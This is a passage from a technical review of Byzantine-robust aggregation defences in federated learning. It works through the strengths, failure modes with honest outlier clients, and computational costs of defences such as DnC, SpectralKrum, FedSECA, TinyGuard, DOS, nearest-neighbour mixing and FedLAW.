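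Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), works in parameter space. The server finds the first principal component of the updates, projects every update onto it, and removes a fixed fraction of the clients with the largest projections. The reasoning is that malicious updates do damage only if they differ strongly from the honest ones in some direction, and such a difference creates variance. For A, B, C, D and M, the projections are −6.3, −7.1, −4.0, −6.5 and 23.9. Removing M, which has the largest projection, leaves exactly the honest average.

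Spectral filtering can also handle the earlier example of seven honest clients and three identical attackers, where Krum selects an attacker. Each honest client scores 0.32 on the first principal component and each attacker scores −0.75, so a server that removes the three clients with the largest absolute scores removes all three attackers. On the same vectors, DOS reduces the attackers' combined weight from 30% to about 10%, although this figure depends on exact ties between the distances. All three rules can work from the same distances, so the choice of detector matters more here than the choice of space.

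In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the worst attack on earlier robust rules reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points. The worst attack on DnC, which they designed specifically against it, reduced accuracy by 6.1 points. Their guarantee that DnC removes malicious updates holds only when honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. On a heterogeneous handwriting dataset, they report that DnC has a substantial advantage only against attackers who cannot see the honest updates.

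*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) reduces each update to five principal components, groups the clients with K-means, and tests each client's model on a separate dataset held by the server. With 20 clients, homogeneous handwritten-digit data and a malicious share of 48%, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 84.4% for FedAvg. Removing PCA lowered the detection rate from 75% to 67%, and removing the separate dataset lowered it to 38%. Most of the protection therefore came from data that a server usually lacks. SecureFed also assigns more trust to clients with larger gradients, which could help an attacker who scales up an update, but the experiments covered only label flipping.

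### SpectralKrum

Tripathi and colleagues combine spectral filtering with Krum. They expect honest training to follow a small number of directions over many rounds, even when clients' data differ. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes the last 50 aggregated updates, drops those with extreme lengths, and uses PCA to find the main directions among the rest.
2. It projects each client's new update onto these directions and selects several clients by Krum's rule, using distances between the projections.
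3. It measures how much of each selected update lies outside the directions and removes any client above a threshold. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the same measure for the past aggregates.
4. It averages the remaining updates.

This method needs more than the current distance matrix, because the distances between clients say nothing about how their updates relate to earlier rounds.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a small network with about 10,000 parameters, and very heterogeneous data. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and two of the ten were malicious in the results below. "Buffer drift" slowly shifts the stored directions. In "adaptive steering", the attacker estimates these directions and keeps most of the harmful update within them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all rounds. The overall column also includes results for a backdoor attack.

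| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Reversed update | Min-Max | Buffer drift | Adaptive steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 39.6 | 53.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 52.4 |
| DnC, filtering by projection | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
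| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 47.7 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 44.9 | 35.7 | 44.8 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

Tripathi and colleagues write that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds DnC and Multi-Krum under the two attacks aimed at spectral methods, but the table shows a tie with Multi-Krum under buffer drift and slightly lower accuracy in the other three comparisons. Multi-Krum without any projection did better overall, so the spectral step did not help in this test. The results also don't show an advantage for either space, since the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the clients, ranked first overall and the trimmed mean, which uses no distances, ranked second.

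An honest client could easily exceed the threshold, because it is based on past aggregates. These are averages, so they are less noisy than single updates, and they lie close to the directions because the server computed the directions from them. If no client passes, the server keeps only the client whose update has the smallest part outside the directions, which could partly explain the low accuracy when there is no attack.

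The default settings are also inconsistent. Trimming 10% from each end leaves 40 of the 50 stored updates, and 40 vectors cannot span the 50 directions the settings require. The paper prescribes the coordinate-wise median in this case, but SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the experiments must have handled it differently.

Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping and Min-Max can produce updates that lie within the normal directions, where their filter cannot detect them. They also note that they tested only one dataset and one small network, with at most three attackers among ten clients, and that none of the attackers adapted to the server's directions in real time.

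### Sign voting in FedSECA

Benjamin and colleagues use comparisons between clients to decide whom to trust, but they make the final decision separately for each parameter. The comparisons use sign concordance, the share of matching signs minus the share of opposite ones. FedSECA then works as follows:

1. It gives each client a concordance ratio, which is the share of clients with which its concordance is positive minus the share with which it is negative. A negative ratio becomes zero.
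2. It shortens long updates to the median length, limits each value to the median magnitude for that parameter, and keeps only the largest 10% of each client's values.
3. For each parameter, the clients vote on the sign, with their concordance ratios as weights.
4. The server averages the values that have the winning sign and ignores the others.

Suppose three honest clients broadly agree, and two attackers send reversed updates. Each honest client has a ratio of (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and each attacker has a ratio of 0. On one parameter, the honest values are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, and both attackers send −0.3. An unweighted vote would go to the negative sign by three to two, giving −0.23. With the weights, the positive sign wins, giving 0.25.

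When Benjamin and colleagues removed the weights, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 under the IPM attack, which sends reversed updates, fell from 0.82 to 0.02. The weights are much less useful against ALIE, whose small shifts leave most signs unchanged. Keeping only large values protects against ALIE instead, and without that step the F1 score under ALIE fell from 0.72 to 0.02. However, the step also lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.81 when there was no attack.

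FedSECA relies on both pairwise comparisons and individual parameters. A single score per client would not have been enough against ALIE, nor would a plain vote on each parameter against IPM.

### Summary statistics in TinyGuard

A server can also describe each update by a short list of statistics. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *TinyGuard*, call such a list a fingerprint. It contains:

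- the Euclidean length, the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value;
- each layer's share of the Euclidean length;
- the mean, variance and skewness of the values;
- the fraction of values that are almost zero;
- the share of the total magnitude held by the largest values.

The server takes the median of each statistic across clients and measures each client's Euclidean distance from this median fingerprint. It removes clients whose distance is unusually large and applies FedAvg to the rest.

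As written, the formula adds up statistics with very different scales. If an update has 220,000 values of about 0.01, the sum of absolute values is 2,200, while no layer's share can exceed 1. A 5% difference in the sum is 110, which would outweigh any possible difference in the layers' shares.

Fingerprints also lose information that distances keep. Negating an update changes only the mean and skewness in its fingerprint, and an attacker can avoid even these changes by reordering the values of an honest update. If a layer's honest update is (3, 1, −1, −3), rearranging it as (−3, −1, 1, 3) negates it but leaves every statistic in the fingerprint unchanged. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is 8.9, twice the length of either, and their cosine distance is 2, the maximum. In a real layer, the positive and negative values would not match perfectly, but an attacker could still reorder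 an honest update to point in nearly the opposite direction and so work against training.

This contradicts Mahdavi and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't be both stealthy and effective. They searched for harmful updates with normal fingerprints and found that the cosine between the update and the harmful direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07 as the fingerprint became more normal. Their gradient-based search evidently missed the reordering.

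In the main experiments, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, TinyGuard was about as accurate as the trimmed mean. Averaged over four simple attacks, its accuracy was 96.7% on handwritten digits, compared with 95.9% for the trimmed mean. On clothing images with a larger pretrained model, it was 69.9%, compared with 70.4%. Mahdavi and colleagues report a stable detection precision of about 0.80 but don't define the measure. If it is the share of honest clients among those accepted, a filter that accepted everyone would also score 0.80.

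### COPOD on raw parameters

The most direct alternative to DOS would be to give COPOD the updates themselves instead of the distances between them, with one row per client and one column per parameter. Benjamin and colleagues count 11.2 million parameters in ResNet-18, so a federation training that model would produce a table with 11.2 million columns and perhaps ten rows. Li and colleagues designed COPOD for tables with many columns, but their largest test had 10,000 columns and a million rows.

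The main difficulty is the size of the scores. With ten clients, each column adds between 0 and 2.30 to a client's left sum. If each client is equally likely to hold any rank, the average contribution is 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.70. Over 11.2 million independent columns, chance alone gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.70 × √11,200,000, or about 2,300.

DOS turns scores into weights with exp(−r), so a client whose score is 100 points higher than another's gets a weight about 10⁴³ times smaller. Even if all ten clients were honest and statistically identical, the one with the lowest score would almost certainly receive nearly all the weight, so the server would be picking a client more or less at random. Real parameters are not independent, but positive dependence between columns makes the gaps larger.

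COPOD could miss an attack that targets only a small share of the parameters. If a malicious client sends the most extreme value for 1,000 parameters and behaves normally elsewhere, its sum rises by about 1,000 × (2.30 − 0.79) = 1,510, which is less than one standard deviation of the chance variation. COPOD ignores how extreme the 1,000 values are, so they could be large enough to wreck the model without raising the sum any further.

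An attack on every parameter would be easy to detect. A client that multiplied all its parameters by 100 would score close to the maximum of 25.8 million, and a computer would round its weight to exactly zero. This would remove the influence that DOS lets a very long vector keep, but only because the weights are so extreme.

Dividing each score by the number of columns would cause the opposite problem. The scaled client would then score 2.30 and an honest client about 0.75, which would leave the scaled client with around 2% of the weight. Because its parameters are 100 times too large, it would still add more than twice the model's normal values to the average. An intermediate scale might work, but someone would have to choose it, and Alkhunaizi and colleagues wanted a method without settings of this kind. Distance matrices avoid most of this problem because they reduce millions of columns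 to ten.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each description

The next table compares the approaches for ten clients and a model with 11.2 million parameters.

| Approach | Numbers per client | Response to a large change in a few parameters | Use of layers | Robustness guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean | 11.2 million | Limits it directly | None | Yes, with enough honest clients |
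| DnC | One projection | Detects it if it dominates the variance | None | Yes, for homogeneous data |
| FedSECA | 11.2 million | Limits it directly | None | None given |
| TinyGuard | 8, plus one per layer | May detect it from the largest value | Each layer's share of the length | None |
| DOS | 10 distances per matrix | Detects it if it changes the distance ranks | None | None |
| COPOD on raw parameters | 11.2 million | Can lose it among the other columns | None | None |

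Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cite a proof that the trimmed mean's error is of the best possible order, but the proof holds only for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. It therefore does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex.

DOS could detect deviations within individual layers if the server computed a separate distance matrix for each one, much as García-Márquez and colleagues ran Krum on each layer. Their network has a dense layer with 1.6 million parameters and a convolutional layer with about 600. Suppose honest noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each parameter, and an attacker behaves normally in the dense layer but replaces its noise in the convolutional layer with a deviation ten times as long. Its distance from an honest client across both layers rises by less than 1%, but in the convolutional layer alone, its distance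 from honest clients is about seven times their distance from each other.

With raw parameters, COPOD could show which parameters made a client look unusual, but a list of millions would need grouping by layer to be readable. With distances, it shows which other clients the suspect is unusually far from or close to. Li and colleagues suggest −ln(0.01) = 4.61 as a possible threshold for calling a single column unusual, but with ten clients no column of parameters or distances can contribute more than ln 10 = 2.30.

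No published study appears to have run the same outlier detector on both raw parameters and distances. Comparisons between DOS and the trimmed mean cannot show which input works better, because the two rules also differ in how they combine the updates. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested four standard detectors on the loss, precision, recall and F1 score of each client's model, rather than on parameters or distances. One-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal cases, classified 97% of clients correctly, compared with 88% for LOF. But they set up the detectors using clients already labelled as honest or malicious, which a server normally cannot do.

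A direct test would need to run the same detector on both tables from the same training rounds and adjust the softmax temperature separately for each table. Otherwise, the much larger scores from the raw parameters would determine the result, regardless of which table separated the attackers better.

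## When being an outlier and being malicious come apart

Defences that score clients by distance mostly rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Honest updates lie close together.
2. Harmful updates lie far from the honest ones.
3. Most clients are honest.
4. Therefore, clients that lie far from most others are malicious.

Each of the three premises can fail in an ordinary federation. An honest hospital may send an outlying update because it treats unusual patients, a harmful update may resemble the honest ones, and a malicious minority may send updates that are closer to one another than the honest updates are.

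### An honest hospital far from the rest

Suppose an honest hospital, R, which specialises in a rare disease, replaces the malicious client in the earlier example. The other four clients are still honest and send A = (10, 0), B = (9, 2), C = (12, 3) and D = (10, −2). Suppose also that the first parameter matters mainly for common diseases and the second for the rare one, and that R sends (3, 12).

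R's vector is exactly as long as C's, so a limit on length would not single R out. But R is between 11.7 and 15.7 away from the other clients, which are at most 5.4 from each other. In both distance matrices, R is the farthest client in every other client's column, so COPOD gives it the highest possible score, 8.05.

| Client | Weight, plain average | Weight, DOS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.21 |
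| B | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The plain average is (8.8, 3.0), while DOS gives (10.5, 0.8). The average without R is (10.25, 0.75), so R has almost no effect on the DOS result. All of these numbers would be the same if a malicious client had sent (3, 12) instead of R.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* measured how much influence real hospitals lose when nobody attacks, though it did not test DOS. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients had 49% to 66% of its equal share of influence under the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping. Unusual hospitals can also be large. On the skin-image data, the median gave the largest centre 48% of its equal share, and Multi-Krum entirely excluded a centre with 1,807 images. Accuracy averaged over the lesion classes was 49.6%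 with plain averaging, 49.4% with centred clipping and 44.3% with the median.

The study also trained models without the largest skin centre, to separate the effect of losing its data from the damage it could do as an attacker. With median aggregation, losing the data lowered performance by 7.5 percentage points, and the attacks lowered it by another 3.8. Excluding a large honest hospital by mistake can therefore do more harm than the attacks that get past a defence. These results come from linear models and federations of four to six sites.

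Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted wrongly flagged clients directly in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*. They used 100 clients with moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. In the attacked runs, 30 of these clients were malicious and used an attack designed against the trimmed mean.

| Defence | Honest clients flagged, no attack | Honest clients flagged, under attack |
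|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 28% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 5% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 15% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 12% |

The paper seems to have swapped the rates for flagged honest clients and missed malicious ones, so the last column corrects for this. The paper reports that FLAME flagged 9% of the honest clients and missed 28% of the malicious ones, with an overall detection accuracy of 78%. That accuracy is only possible if FLAME flagged 28% of the honest clients and missed 9% of the malicious ones, since 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.91 ≈ 0.78.

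### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that a server can mistake an honest outlier for a malicious client. They address this with nearest neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours before the server applies an ordinary robust rule.

They tested mixing on handwritten digits, with very heterogeneous data split across 17 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

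| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

These gains are large, although accuracy without attackers was 98.0%. Each figure is the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which overstates the final accuracy of runs that later deteriorated. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) concludes that distance-based defences are not applicable to heterogeneous data. The gains from mixing suggest that this conclusion is too broad. The survey also counts FoolsGold as one of these defences, although FoolsGold works only if honest clients differ.

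The theoretical improvement is smaller for a small federation. If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, which limits its squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates, then adding mixing gives a coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For Krum with one malicious client among 100, the bound falls from 6.1 to 0.6. With one among ten, it rises from 6.8 to 6.9. The formula improves on Krum's own bound only when fewer than about 10% of clients are malicious.

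Mixing does not restore R's influence either. With f = 1, A, B, C and D all become (10.25, 0.75) and R becomes (8.5, 4.25). Both Krum and the median then return (10.25, 0.75), which contains nothing from R. This is consistent with the guarantee even if R is honest and D is the malicious client. The honest average would then be (8.5, 4.25), and the squared error of 15.3 is less than half the honest variance of 32.4. R's distance from the others makes the variance so large that the server can ignore R and still meet the guarantee.

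### The error that no rule can avoid

Better algorithms can't remove this problem entirely. In the earlier example, where four clients send 0 and a fifth sends 1, the server can't tell whether the honest average is 0 or 1/4, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1/8 in one of the two cases.

Allouah and colleagues give the general form, which builds on earlier work. As before, G² limits the mean squared difference between the honest gradients and their average. For any algorithm, there are cases in which the squared length of the honest average gradient at the final model is at least of the order of

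(f/n) · G²

Doubling the differences between hospitals quadruples this unavoidable error. Mixing keeps the error within a constant factor of the best possible, but that factor can be large for ten clients.

A fixed limit G² is often unrealistic, because honest gradients may differ more when they are longer. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow the mean squared difference to be as large as

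G² + B² · |average honest gradient|²

They prove that no algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the familiar one half when B is 0 and falls to one third when B is 1. Two honest clients with gradients θ and 0 are enough to make B equal to 1, since their variance and the square of their average are both θ²/4.

An honest majority is therefore not always enough. At B = 1, a federation of ten could tolerate three malicious clients but not four, the number used in many of the DOS experiments. The proof covers the worst case, so a defence may still withstand a particular attack even when malicious clients exceed the limit.

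### Harm within the honest spread

A distance test that accepts every honest update must also accept other vectors that lie equally close. Let ρ be the largest distance between any two honest updates. A vector within ρ of every honest update gives the server no reason, on distance alone, to reject it. If f of the n accepted vectors each differ from the honest average by δ, a plain average moves by

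(f/n) · δ

Since δ can't be longer than ρ here, the shift in one round is at most fρ/n. This bound is reassuring when honest clients are similar, but R alone raises ρ from 5.4 to 15.7. Small shifts can also add up over many rounds if they point in the same direction.

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of where the server's result may lie. The classical condition requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, the set of all their weighted averages. The paper finds this too strict for practical rules and proposes a ball around the honest updates instead. The smallest ball enclosing A, B, C and D has a radius of 2.7, and adding R increases it to 7.8. A result can satisfy either condition and still work poorly for some hospitals.

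Distances between updates also don't show which patients an update would harm. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attacker can make a model less fair while keeping accuracy and update size within the normal range. Its defence weights clients by an explicit fairness score instead of distance. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* found a similar effect on the heart-disease data. Malicious updates within the honest spread did the least average damage of all the attacks tested, but under median aggregation they lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital by 9.5 points, compared with 0.3 points under plain averaging.

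Staying close to honest updates also limits what an attacker can achieve. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied Min-Max and a closely related attack, both of which keep malicious updates within the honest spread. In earlier tests, clients mostly sent single gradients or the result of very short training. When clients instead trained for five passes over their data, Min-Max did little damage on shopping records and handwritten characters, even with no defence, because the malicious updates were too small to cancel the progress made by the honest ones.

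This conflicts with the FedSECA comparison, where Min-Max defeated DOS on all three datasets. But in that comparison at least 29% of clients were malicious, compared with 20% in FedReview, and the attackers adjusted their updates to the defence. Zheng and colleagues' finding shows that an update can pass a distance test without doing much harm, but not that every update that passes is harmless.

### Copies and temporary majorities

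Honest clients can be the majority without forming the tightest group. If their updates are widely scattered, a few malicious clients that copy each other are closer together than any honest pair. This is how Krum selected an attacker in an earlier example.

A malicious client can also copy an unusual honest one. Suppose two malicious clients join the five hospitals and both send R's vector, (3, 12). Five of the seven clients are honest, and each copy is identical to an honest update, but the server now receives three updates that reflect R's patients instead of one.

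| | Weight of all copies of R's vector | New global model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no copies | 20% | (8.8, 3.0) |
| DOS, no copies | 0.4% | (10.5, 0.8) |
| Plain average, two copies | 43% | (7.1, 5.6) |
| DOS, two copies | 72% | (5.1, 9.1) |

DOS ignores R when it appears once but gives its vector most of the weight when there are three identical copies, and it does worse than plain averaging in both cases. The weight changes because COPOD's rule for ties makes three identical outliers look much less unusual than one. In the cosine matrix, the copies also change the sign of the skewness in their own columns, so their closeness to each other no longer raises their outlier scores. PyOD's formula gives the copies less weight, but still 41%.

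In the handwritten-digit experiment with 17 clients, copying an honest client reduced the median's accuracy to 64.0%, while all four rules with mixing stayed at 96% or above. A server can easily find exact copies, but near-copies may come from two honest hospitals with similar patients. *ProDiGy* (2025) scores clients on both proximity and dissimilarity, so being close to others doesn't always count in a client's favour.

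Malicious clients can also form a temporary majority when the server samples only some of the clients in each round. Sampling more clients makes this much less likely. In the earlier example, where 20% of a large population is malicious, increasing the sample from 10 to 30 clients per round lowers the chance of a malicious majority in at least one of 500 rounds from about 96% to about 3%.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) proposes another remedy, in which the server aggregates the sampled clients' messages together with the latest message from every client it did not sample, so malicious clients never form a majority of the messages. But the stored messages become outdated. If the server samples 10% of clients per round, a client waits ten rounds on average between turns, and part of its distance from the others may be due to the age of its message.

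### A signal that fades over rounds

Even a malicious client that stands out at first may become harder to distinguish in later rounds. In *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026) summed the layer-by-layer Euclidean distances between each pair of clients' models, then averaged each client's distances to the others. They skipped the first round because random starting parameters made the distances too noisy. In the second round of FedAvg, a client that had flipped all its labels was clearly separate from the others, but it was less so later. They attribute this decline to aggregation, because every client restarts from a global model that already contains the malicious client's influence.

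To reduce chance errors, they repeated the two-round test five times and flagged any client that was in the top 10% by distance at least four times. The simulations used vibration readings from machine bearings.

| Scenario | Most times any one client stood out, of five |
|---|---|
| All labels flipped at one client | 5 |
| One client's measurements and labels corrupted | 4 |
| Some labels wrong at random | 3 |
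| Honest clients with skewed data | 2 |

Repetition removes differences that change from run to run, but not a lasting difference such as R's rare patients. R would probably stand out all five times. The study did not test a single unusual honest client among clients that resemble each other. A test in the second round also can't catch a client that turns malicious later. Because attackers may be active in some rounds and not in others, Dou and colleagues exclude suspicious clients only for the current round.

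### Comparing clients with their own past

A client's history offers a way to protect R, because a specialist hospital may differ from the others but still be consistent with itself. Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use history to decide whether to filter at all. The server compares each client's model with the last one it accepted from that client and with the last global model, using cosine similarity. Only if one of these similarities is too low does it look for outliers. It then measures each model's Euclidean distance from the last global model and removes any client whose distance exceeds

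μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the chance of removing a given honest client is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

For λ = 3, this is about 0.15%. But the bound assumes honest clients are all drawn from one distribution, and R's distance may be large in every round for a benign reason.

The rule also works poorly in small federations, because a client's large distance also increases σ. None of n values can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean. For ten clients this limit is 2.85, so with λ = 3 the server could never remove a client, however extreme its update.

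Checking clients' past behavior can't expose one that has been malicious from the start and behaves consistently. Even so, FLDetector, which uses this history, collapsed in only two of the 21 tests in the FedSECA comparison. But it flagged a third of honest clients in Dou and colleagues' test without an attack.

Clients can also send a running average of their current and past gradients, known as momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) combines this with averaging random groups of updates before applying a robust rule. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the running average, independent noise falls to about 23% of its original size. Momentum therefore reduces the differences between honest clients that are due to chance, but not those that arise because their patients differ.

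### Testing models on trusted data

A server with its own clean data, as in FLTrust, does not have to rely on comparing clients with each other. But if that data contains no rare cases, the server has no reason to trust R.

Dou and colleagues designed SafeFL to avoid needing a representative dataset by creating artificial data. The server records the global model over the first 25 to 30 rounds and constructs 100 examples that would move a model along the same path if it were trained on them. It then computes each client's loss on these examples. One version accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median, and another clusters clients by loss and accepts the largest cluster.

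In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the clustering version flagged no honest clients, with or without the attack on the trimmed mean. The median version should, by construction, reject about half of the clients in every round, so it is hard to explain how it classified 94% of clients correctly when all were honest, as the paper reports.

The original argument also applies to SafeFL. During the recorded rounds, the server clusters the clients' models and keeps only the largest cluster. If this step excludes R, the artificial examples will reflect the other hospitals, and R's model may do badly on them.

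FedReview has other clients test the updates on their own training data. Each reviewer ranks the updates by loss and estimates how many are harmful, and the server combines the reviews by majority vote. Under a strong reversed-update attack on CIFAR-10, FedReview reached 84.6% accuracy and Multi-Krum reached 10.0%. Without an attack, FedReview matched FedAvg at 87.8%. The vote also requires most reviewers to be honest. Even honest reviewers at general hospitals might rank R's model poorly because it does not suit their patients. When clients' data is heterogeneous, reviewers balance the classes in their test sample, but a hospital with no cases of a disease can't test an update on that disease.

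### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, don't use a fixed formula to turn scores into weights. Their method, FedLAW, chooses the model θ and the client weights wᵢ together to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

where fᵢ is client i's loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number may be above zero. In each round, the server sends out a trial model, and the clients return their losses and gradients on it. The server then adjusts the weights, allowing for their effect on the next model.

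Pairwise distances reappear in the mathematics. If vᵢ is client i's gradient and α is the size of the training step, the quantity that the server minimises is approximately

Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ − α Σᵢ wᵢ|vᵢ|² + (α/2) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ|vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The paper prints the underlying identity with the wrong sign and without the factor of one half, but the correct version supports the same reasoning. FedLAW favours clients with low losses, long gradients and small distances to other favoured clients. The preference for long gradients could help an attacker, so the guarantee assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server can clip gradients to limit their length.

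This formula would also put R at a disadvantage. It excludes R if we treat the five example vectors as gradients, give every client the same loss and allow four equal weights. R could be included if its loss were lower, but a hospital with difficult cases is more likely to have a high loss.

In experiments with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, FedLAW did better than the other defences on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. Under label flipping it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best. This was outside Bulyan's guarantee, which covers at most 49 malicious clients out of 200. With more heterogeneous data and reversed gradients, FedLAW's lead was about three percentage points. These are average accuracies, so they do not show how well the model worked for unusual clients.

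Parsa and colleagues' error bound has separate terms for differences in clients' losses, differences in their gradients, and sampling noise. Larger training batches remove only the sampling noise, which is consistent with the lower bound for heterogeneous data. In their experiments, the weights usually settled within 20 rounds. Their convergence proof requires the adjustments to the weights to shrink towards zero, so the server could be slow to react if a trusted client turned malicious later in training.

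## The cost and privacy of computing every pairwise distance

Comparing every pair of clients takes computation that grows with the square of the number of clients, and it requires the server to read each client's update, which many federations would rather hide from it. Plain averaging avoids both problems.

### Counting the work

With n clients there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and computing each distance takes one pass over all d parameters. For ten clients and the 11.2 million parameters of ResNet-18, the server makes 45 passes and compares about 504 million pairs of numbers. With 256 clients, it makes 32,640 passes and about 366 billion comparisons. COPOD then ranks only 65,536 numbers per distance matrix, less than 1% of the number of parameters in a single update.

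Benjamin and colleagues timed one aggregation of a model this size on a CPU. The times are in seconds:

| Rule | 4 clients | 16 clients | 64 clients | 256 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.69 | 11.5 |
| Geometric median | 0.86 | 2.61 | 11.5 | 48.6 |
| Krum | 0.59 | 6.28 | 95.8 | 1,607 |
| FedSECA | 4.87 | 37.8 | 456 | 8,073 |
| DOS | 2.66 | 32.7 | 503 | 8,663 |

DOS compares every pair of clients and needed almost two and a half hours for 256 of them. FedSECA also compares every pair and is about as slow. The geometric median uses only the distance from each client to the current estimate of the centre, so its time grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients.

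These implementations were not optimised, and the supplement lists two processors for the same benchmark, so the times are mainly useful for comparing the rules. Even that comparison is affected by the code, which probably explains much of why DOS took over five times as long as Krum with 256 clients, when a second distance matrix should only about double the work. For ten hospitals, the table implies roughly 13 seconds per round, which is very little compared with their training time.

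### One matrix product

The server can get both distance matrices from a single multiplication. Let X be the table with one client's vector in each row. The product G = XXᵀ contains every inner product, with the squared lengths on its diagonal, so

squared Euclidean distance = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

cosine distance = 1 − Gᵢⱼ / √(Gᵢᵢ Gⱼⱼ)

For A = (10, 0) and B = (9, 2), the inner products A·A, B·B and A·B are 100, 85 and 90. The squared Euclidean distance is 100 + 85 − 180 = 5, and the cosine distance is 1 − 90/√8,500 = 0.024.

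For 256 clients, the product takes about 1.5 trillion additions and multiplications. A machine that performs 100 billion per second would finish in 15 seconds if it can hold the 11.5 gigabytes of updates in memory.

The shortcut can lose precision when the vectors are long and close together, as full parameter vectors are. Near 10,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. If two models have squared lengths of about 10,000 and a squared distance of 0.001, the subtraction returns mostly rounding error, which could scramble the ranks that COPOD depends on. The server can avoid this by using 64-bit numbers or, for the Euclidean matrix, by first subtracting the old global model from each client's model.

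### Random projection

The server could also shorten the vectors before comparing them. Random projection multiplies each d-dimensional update by a random k × d matrix, where k is much smaller than d. Each row of the matrix produces a weighted sum of all the entries in the update, and the random errors in the estimated distances largely average out over the k rows.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, compute the clients' weights from the shortened vectors and apply them to the original updates. To keep every squared distance within a fraction ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, they require

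k ≥ (18/ε²) · (n + 2 ln(2/δ))

For 256 clients, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, k is about 19,200, and each distance then takes about 580 times less work.

A dense matrix would cancel this gain, because it would have 215 billion entries and multiplying all the updates by it would take about 150 times as much work as computing the distances directly. The matrix therefore has to be sparse or have a special structure. Zuo and colleagues use a sparse one and give the server's total computation as on the order of nd. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) apply two small matrices to each layer, one to its rows and one to its columns. Compressing ResNet-18 to half its size and expanding it again took 155 milliseconds on a CPU.

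For rules with a robustness guarantee, such as Krum, projection multiplies the part of the error bound due to attackers by (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 3 for ε = 0.5. DOS has no such bound, and its ranks are sensitive to small errors. With k = 19,200, a projected distance is typically off by about 0.5%. In a large model, the distances between honest clients can differ by less than that, and their weights would then be partly random. A distant attacker would still rank last.

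A projection also maps most directions to zero. An attacker who knew the matrix in advance could add a very large vector along one of these directions without changing any projected distance, and the server would include the full vector in its average. The server should therefore draw a new matrix in each round, after the updates arrive. In the method of Shestakov and colleagues, the clients do know the matrix, but the server builds the new model from the compressed messages, so anything the matrix removes never reaches the model.

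Comparing a random sample of parameters would take less computation but be riskier. As Shestakov and colleagues point out, the comparison misses a change to one parameter unless the sample includes that parameter. A sample of 19,200 out of 11.2 million would include it only 0.17% of the time.

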